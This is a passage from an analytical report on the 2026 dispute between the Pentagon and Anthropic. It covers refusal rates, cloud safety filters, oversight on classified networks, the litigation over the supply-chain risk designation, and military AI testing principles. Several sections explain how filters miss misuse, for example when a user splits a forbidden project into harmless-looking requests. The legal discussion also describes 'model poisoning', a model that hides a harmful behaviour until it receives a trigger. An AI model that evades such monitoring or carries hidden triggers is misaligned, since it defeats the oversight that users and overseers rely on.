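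Refusals enforce a contract imprecisely. A model that has learned to avoid discussing explosives may also refuse to help a bomb-disposal team. More importantly, the model has only the text it is given. In the example above, it receives a table of coordinates and an instruction to match them to addresses. The same request would be acceptable if the phones belonged to members of a foreign army, and a user who wants an answer can leave out who owns them.

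A filter, often called a classifier, is a separate program that checks what users ask and what the model answers. It can block an exchange or flag it for a person to read. The company can update a filter in an afternoon without retraining the model, but only if it controls the computers that run the filter. This is why OpenAI emphasizes its "safety stack", its name for these layers of protection. Anthropic does not control the computers that run Claude Gov.

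Government models are usually more permissive than commercial ones. Reason cites a report in The Verge that Claude's government versions "have looser guardrails", and notes that Anthropic has not published the modified principles behind them. Some loosening is sensible, because intelligence analysts need a model that will summarise material about subjects such as bomb-making. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed only the refusals that obstruct legitimate work.

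Software limits can also conflict with an "any lawful use" clause. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks the command's profiles and the Pentagon insists they are legal. Tillipman points out that the published terms do not settle whether the filter or the permission prevails. Hegseth's memo suggests he would want the filter removed. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

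### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Biddle's records include a contract document, labelled P00003, that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". P00003 is a later version of the July 2025 agreement and lists testing and refining these models among OpenAI's tasks. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

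Biddle reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the final agreement does not contain it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that it might be a draft, promised an explanation, and then stopped answering questions. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Finally, a Pentagon spokesman said that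 the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's version could well be true. Large offices sometimes release the wrong file, and the February 6 paper does not show which text of P00003 the company accepted. The spokesman's word "active" leaves open what earlier contracts contained, but OpenAI's denial covers those too. The two sides could settle the dispute by releasing the final text, but neither has. The February 27 version, which covers classified networks, has a section under the same Mission Models heading, but the government has redacted the entire section.

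Both accounts agree that if the document was a draft, the Pentagon wrote the phrase and wanted a model that seldom refuses. Such a model would not by itself break OpenAI's red lines, since a contract can forbid a use that the software allows. But enforcing those red lines would depend more on filters and people.

### Detecting a breach on a classified network

Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Anthropic can't read the military's prompts on this network, so he probably couldn't have known. A named restriction may be the clearest of the three clauses, but on such a network the company depends on the customer to obey it.

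OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its filters can scan the traffic, but breaches can be hard to find among many innocent prompts. In a hypothetical system with 100,000 users who each send ten prompts a day, a filter that wrongly flags one innocent prompt in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms daily. If a forbidden project produced 20 prompts in a day and the filter caught them all, about 2% of that day's flags would be correct. A more lenient filter would produce fewer false alarms but miss more breaches. A user could also split the project into small requests that each look harmless.

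Someone with a security clearance then has to read the flagged prompts. OpenAI's February 27 contract provides for company engineers who can work in places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. These engineers would understand the purpose of a request much better than a filter could. But their job is to make the system useful, they depend on the military for access, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling managers without clearance what they saw. The Pentagon has over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so a handful of engineers will miss most of what happens.

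The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government has blacked out completely. It may set out a serious inspection procedure or only cover maintenance. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept had not yet received their agreements for classified networks.

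A more promising arrangement would be for the military to keep a complete log of prompts and let an inspector with clearance examine it. The inspector could tell the company whether its terms had been broken without revealing secrets. This would work only if users couldn't edit the log and the inspector were protected from the officials under inspection. A former Pentagon AI official raised a similar worry with The Intercept, asking whether a one-star general could report misuse without the defence secretary moving him elsewhere. The published terms of the agreements don't create such an inspector.

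Without inspection, a company has to rely on leaks, journalists and lawsuits. Lawsuits are difficult because a person who suspects that the military has profiled her usually can't prove it, and courts may dismiss her case for that reason or because the government claims that a trial would expose state secrets.

A company that found a breach would have few ways to stop it. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier in a dispute generally has to keep working and seek money later. The statute behind this process does not cover other transaction agreements, so a company working under one has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract, but by then the military would already have the profiles. A company may also be unable to terminate. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep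 Claude running if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

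## What a government can do when a company refuses

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead keep Claude in military systems by invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions. Hegseth went ahead with the designation, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he had the right to.

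### Five measures, from mild to severe

An American government has at least five ways to respond to a supplier that rejects its terms.

| Measure | Legal basis | Reach | Outcome for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying elsewhere | The government's freedom to choose suppliers | Future purchases | Nobody disputes this right |
| Cancelling contracts | The terms of each contract | Existing work | Accounts differ on whether this happened |
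| Supply-chain risk designation | Laws of 2010 and 2018 | Suppliers and subcontractors for certain systems | One court struck it down under the 2010 law; another upheld it under the 2018 law |
| Order to all agencies | The president's authority over the executive branch | The whole federal government | A court blocked it |
| Compulsion | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The company's own output | Hegseth threatened it but did not use it |

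A government needs no special power to buy from another company. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told an appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In practice, switching can be slow. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Claude.

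Standard federal contracts let officials end the work early if they pay for what the supplier has already done. Under an other transaction agreement, the terms for ending work early depend on what the two sides negotiated. The Constitution generally bars officials from ending a contract to punish the contractor's speech, although courts weigh the speech against the government's need to run its operations. When a judge in the Anthropic litigation asked a government lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not say yes or no. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in court that the company's federal contracts were still in place.

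Cancelling a contract does not remove a product that reaches the military inside another company's software, as Claude did through Palantir, but designating the company a supply-chain risk can. Two laws allow this. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign powers would tamper with the Pentagon's computer systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces. He must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, contains a similar power at 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges to its use go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

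Neither law lets the defence secretary ban a supplier from the entire government. President Trump relied on his general authority over federal agencies when he ordered such a ban on February 27. An order of this kind also applies to offices that have nothing to do with defence. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the housing finance regulator said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

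The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets the president make a company sell, by requiring it to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other work. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. It is much less clear that the government can use the Act to remove the conditions a company attaches to its product. Under the rules for such orders, a supplier can generally turn one down if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

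An order to supply the existing Claude Gov without restrictions would have been easy to carry out, because the restrictions existed only as written terms. An order to train a more compliant model would have raised harder questions, including whether the government can make engineers write software they object to.

### From the January directive to the removal order

The negotiations began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop all its use restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed, largely from undisputed facts.

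From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On January 9, a directive from Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory. On January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

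The argument also became public. In an essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At the meeting on February 24, according to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He set the deadline for 5 p.m. on February 27.

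Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he thought some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" by trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He ordered every agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the heaviest users. He said that if the company was unhelpful in that period, he would force it to comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

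A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred even a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

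Michael completed a four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday, March 2. He argued that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does, and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

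Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on both laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. The California court dates the order to March 5. Counting from March 6, the 180 days ended on September 2.

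Anthropic had meanwhile added to the bad feeling. The Information published a memo in which Amodei told staff that OpenAI's new safety arrangement with the Pentagon was "safety theater" and that much of the two organisations' messaging was "straight up lies". The government later cited the memo in court, but the article is dated March 4, the day after the determination, so the article can't have been a reason for it.

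### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's public directive and the designation under the 2010 law. She ruled against all three on August 27, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied heavily on the officials' own words, such as Michael's memo, which gave the company's press statements as a reason the risk had grown. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high-level security clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.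 Lin saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before preparing the legal findings, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. The record gives this some support, since Hegseth's ultimatum came two days before Amodei's statement and depended only on whether the company accepted the clause. But the government weakened its argument by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. If the government had really feared this, Anthropic's signature would not have removed the fear, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed.

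The government's technical case changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. By March 24, after Anthropic had explained that it has no access to installed models, his new declaration discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers later called this threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide a harmful behaviour in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

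Testing can't rule out poisoning completely, since a model could behave normally until it receives a trigger that no tester tried. That is also true of models from OpenAI and Google, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Its case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular. The evidence for distrust was thin. The claim about an "approval role" was based on a December meeting where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. The claim about questioning during operations was based on a remark that an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

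Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a company arguing openly about a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The Pentagon's rules called for its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

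Lin held that due process entitled an American company to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the government labelled it a danger, except in an emergency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Advance notice would have given Anthropic a chance to correct the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic could access installed models.

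The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. It won on one claim, because Lin found that Anthropic had not proved Trump lacked any legal power to order agencies to stop using a product. A president might therefore be able to give such an order for a better reason.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three judges who heard the Washington case had already shown some sympathy for the Pentagon. On April 8, during the war with Iran, they declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. They also described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus for the determination", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department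 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). But Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao outvoted her when the court ruled on September 25 in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk under the 2018 law.

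The judges disagreed about the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law. It covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation, among other things. Anthropic said this describes hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave the words neutral dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it. On this reading, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

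Henderson thought the majority had read the words out of context. She concluded from the text and its history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Suppose a firm sells the navy a mapping program with a licence for 500 users, and the program locks when a 501st logs in. The majority's definitions seem to cover this, because the firm controls how its product operates and declines to allow a use, even though the navy agreed to the limit when it bought the program. Hegseth's successors would still have to find that excluding the firm was necessary for national security, and most would surely just buy another licence. But the definitions themselves would do little to stop an official who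 wanted to pressure the firm.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate", which suggests that manipulation need not be malicious. The word "otherwise" supports Henderson's reading, since it implies that manipulation resembles the sabotage and data theft listed before it. His reading seems more natural for a law about securing supply chains, but the majority's is not absurd.

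The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the designation followed from the company's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Katsas described the danger to operations as the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

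Some products do carry that danger, but contract terms like Anthropic's can't shut anything down. A model's training might make it refuse a request, but the Pentagon can find many such refusals in testing, and every developer trains its models to refuse some things. The majority's concern seems to apply more to OpenAI's cloud filters than to Claude Gov.

### Why the courts disagreed

The difference in wording between the two laws is part of the explanation. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, words that are hard to apply to a supplier that bargains openly. The 2018 law uses the broader verb "manipulate". A judge could therefore consistently accept the designation under the 2018 law and reject it under the 2010 law.

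The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached private business, neither of which had much to do with the safety of military systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Anthropic's refusal of the contract is a plausible reason for excluding it from military systems, but it can't explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth wanted civilian firms to shun the company. A wish to make an example of Anthropic explains both better.

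But the two rulings still conflict after one separates the laws and the actions. Both courts examined Hegseth's determination of March 3, and in both cases the government's reasons came largely from Michael's memo. Lin read the memo's complaints about the press as evidence of retaliation, while the majority in Washington saw a dispute about contract terms. The main difference was how much each court trusted the Pentagon's judgment. According to CCIA, the majority called for "more deference" on national security questions. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but still wanted some concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product.

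Lin's argument about the facts is stronger. Deference makes most sense when officials know things that judges don't, such as what a foreign spy agency is planning. Here the government filed its entire record publicly, and it had dropped its main technical claim by the time Lin ruled. Officials had also proposed to compel the company to supply the military, and they kept negotiating with it after declaring it a threat. A government that feared sabotaged software would probably not want to force more of it into its own systems, although these positions are not strictly contradictory, since a supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy.

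The government's later dealings with Anthropic support the same conclusion. After the company announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This rule addresses the fear of interference directly and applies to every supplier. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic for a similar promise in March, a much milder measure than a designation.

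### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the panel let the Pentagon act without a prior hearing and overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Full appeals courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will in this case. Morse finds that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The question was still open when Morse wrote on November 20. The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing in November and records no settlement.

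In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April. At both sides' request, the appeals court put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal her final ruling too. If the two appeals courts interpret the Constitution differently on the same facts, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

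For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from those that contractors run for it. It cannot stop contractors from using Claude in their other business, and civilian agencies can buy it. Anthropic would be in roughly the same position if the Pentagon had simply switched to another supplier, except that its reputation has been damaged and other firms cannot build its products into their military software.

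### Who should decide

The Pentagon mainly argues that a private supplier must not hold a veto over lawful operations. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, while fifteen supported Anthropic. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, says a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war.

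This argument is strong when the supplier can intervene during an operation. If a commander had to call Anthropic mid-operation for an exception to the policy, the company would have something close to a veto. Michael's account of the December meeting suggests such an arrangement. But Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an operation, and Amodei denied wanting any say over particular ones.

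The accountability argument also supports less than Hegseth wanted. It is a good reason for the military to avoid depending on a supplier whose terms it can't accept, but it doesn't justify keeping a civilian agency from using that supplier to summarise public comments, or stopping a defence contractor's accounts department from buying a subscription.

Anthropic argues that a seller may decline uses for which its product is unfit. A ladder maker can say its ladders will not hold more than 150 kilograms without claiming to run the building site. The argument fits the restriction on autonomous weapons well, since the developer is in a good position to know where its model fails. By the same logic, the restriction should weaken if tests later show that a model can do the job.

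Anthropic justified the surveillance restriction partly on the same ground, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its deeper objection was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Better testing won't settle that objection, because it is a judgment about what the law should be. Anthropic is entitled to refuse to take part, as any citizen or company might be, but it has a weaker claim to bind the military to its view when another supplier is willing to do the work.

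Others, including the procurement lawyer Tillipman, say that Congress should decide. Elected legislators could set limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons that would apply to every supplier, so no company would have to risk its business to defend them. Members have proposed several such bills, but Congress has passed none. These laws would not settle the whole dispute, because companies will sometimes object to uses that Congress has allowed. Congress would need to decide separately whether the government may punish a supplier for its terms, and the simplest way would be to narrow the definition in the 2018 law.

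The military should therefore choose which lawful operations to carry out, and a company should choose what it sells. When these choices conflict, they can stop working together, as Amodei offered, but this takes months when the military has only one suitable model.

### Whether the episode deters other suppliers

A harsh response could discourage companies from refusing the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth presumably wanted that effect. It could also discourage them from selling to the Pentagon at all, which would leave the military with fewer products to choose from.

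There is fairly good but indirect evidence that companies have become more reluctant to refuse. OpenAI and Google both accepted the Pentagon's terms after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. But they also had commercial reasons to sign, and xAI had agreed before the designation, so the threat can't explain every agreement.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a brief from groups that represent government contractors, describes "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely,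 according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A designation can therefore affect civilian business that the law doesn't restrict, because cautious firms may go further than the ruling requires.

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Its revenue has instead grown very quickly. Lin gave this growth little weight because she had suspended most of the measures within a month. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that a large company with many civilian customers can survive an exclusion that covers only military systems.

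There is much less evidence that companies are leaving the defence market. Trade Associations (2026), a brief to the D.C. Circuit from four technology lobby groups, argues that the Pentagon's disregard for established procedure destabilises government contracting. CCIA, one of the four, later warned of more uncertainty for commercial firms that want to work on national security. These groups represent companies that want more protection against the government, and neither document counts the firms that have left. The Pentagon soon found other AI suppliers.

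The deterrent effect of a designation may not show up in a list of signed contracts. A company that fears one might accept the "any lawful use" clause but say less about its model's weaknesses, because the case against Anthropic came to include its own warnings about Claude. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of leading AI companies said they feared that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. If they are right, the Pentagon could have plenty of suppliers and still learn too late that one of their models is unfit for a task.

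## Shared commitments to reliable and tested military AI

A model that fails unpredictably can get troops killed and lose its developer the contract, so reliability looks like a subject on which armed forces and AI companies could agree even while they disagree about permitted uses. Both have made mostly sensible promises about reliability, but few of those promises describe a test that a model could fail.

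### Why both sides want systems that work

In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre argues that armed forces need rules for AI even if autonomy is neither illegal nor unethical in itself, because they want their weapons to do what they expect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but because of the automation they poorly understood what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Commanders therefore have a practical reason, apart from ethics, to prevent such failures.

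Scharre also compares two cyber weapons. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya lacked such safeguards, and in 2017 it spread beyond its Ukrainian targets and caused $10 billion in damage. The comparison suggests that safeguards need not make a weapon ineffective. However, Stuxnet's programmers could write out each condition for an attack, and nobody can write out the conditions inside a language model in the same way.

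Developers have their own reason to want military AI to be reliable, since a well-publicised failure in a war could frighten off banks and hospitals that use the same model. Scharre adds that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold back adoption far more than ethical rules do, which fits what Bowne heard from AI firms. If Scharre is right, better testing would not have to slow adoption.

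Errors affect militaries and AI companies differently, though. A base commander who expects a rocket attack may accept nine false alarms for each real one, because the alternative is no warning. The developer benefits little from the warning and may get much of the blame if a false alarm leads to a strike on civilians. A company may also want to sell a system before it has finished testing it, and a general may want to buy it. Both have a reason to test, but they still have to negotiate how much error is acceptable for each use.

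### The Asilomar principles as a starting point

De Spiegeleire and colleagues were looking for common ground before frontier models existed. In their 2017 report for HCSS, they urged small and medium-sized defence organisations to begin a dialogue with AI researchers and called the Asilomar principles "an excellent starting point". These 23 principles came from a conference held in California that year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology.

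Several of the principles suit military work. AI systems should be safe throughout their working life, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. Humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and rival developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another principle is to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A defence ministry would find this much harder to accept if its opponents were building such weapons.

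The list would work better as an agenda for a first meeting than as a contract, because none of its principles specifies an error rate, an inspector or the consequences of a breach. A supplier that skipped a test could also say that verification had not been "feasible".

De Spiegeleire and colleagues thought talks about preventing conflict and strengthening societies against it might go better than debates about "killer drones". By prevention they meant using data to find the causes of a conflict early and steer people away from violence. They expected the public to accept this more readily than autonomous strikes.

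That seems right for software that forecasts food shortages or plans evacuations. But De Spiegeleire and colleagues also suggested that AI might prevent harm by "nudging" individuals away from harmful intentions. To do this at home, a government would have to analyse the data of many people it had no reason to suspect. They did insist that governments address privacy and obtain society's approval. Still, such analysis is close to the domestic mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support, although it allowed offensive cyber operations. Companies may therefore object to a use of AI even when it involves no weapon.

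### What the Pentagon has promised

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which Mishra and colleagues explain as follows. Responsibility means taking adequate care, and equitability means minimising unintended bias. Traceability requires staff with the skills and methods to use a system properly. Reliability requires the military to define a system's uses, then test and monitor it across those uses. Governability requires looking for unintended consequences in advance and building in a way to switch the system off.

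The reliability principle contains a useful idea, that a system can be reliable only for a stated use. A model that translates Russian very well may be useless for counting tanks. But the principle lets whoever runs the project decide what error rate is acceptable. Britain and India have published similar principles, and Mishra and colleagues expect each country to apply them differently.

Directive 3000.09 is much more specific, but it covers only weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot. For a ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles, the captain's decision to switch on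 the automatic mode may be enough, but a drone that finds and attacks vehicles in a crowded town would need much more human judgement.

The directive bans no type of weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed when the update came out, according to Breaking Defense. It requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off or ask an operator for instructions. These rules are meant to make "unintended engagements" less likely. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the 2012 definition of that term, which covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

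An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers consider the weapon's testing, legal review and means of human control. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, including many that protect ships and bases from missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive a review when the military need is urgent.

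The directive also requires the people who use these weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

Most current uses of frontier models are probably not subject to the senior reviews. If a model ranks twenty possible targets and an officer chooses one, the officer has selected the target, so the software is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This makes sense, because an error in the ranking can kill people just as an error in a missile can. But reviewing every new version of the model would slow improvements, so the Pentagon would have to decide which changes require one.

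Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also calls for tighter definitions, because people often use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. This confusion can be dangerous when a term determines how much testing a weapon gets.

### What changed in 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the memoranda as an agenda for working at "wartime speed". Under the new AI strategy, the military was to receive the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy described moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not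 quite do what people want. It also tied "responsible AI" to models without ideological tuning or supplier limits on lawful use.

Thirty days is enough time to run a new model through existing automated tests, but not to design those tests or to find out how analysts behave after relying on the model for several months. The Pentagon could therefore meet the target responsibly only if it had prepared most of the testing beforehand.

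President Trump gave testing more emphasis on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy and orders agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These four qualities would require different tests of, for example, a model that reads intercepted radio messages and flags any that suggest an attack on a base.

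| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | A test for the radio model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How many real warnings does it miss? |
| Robustness | It maintains its performance in varied circumstances, even outside its intended conditions | Does it miss more when the signal is poor? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Can officials make it prefer a false alarm to a missed warning? |
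| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Will staff notice a rise in errors, and can they stop using it? |

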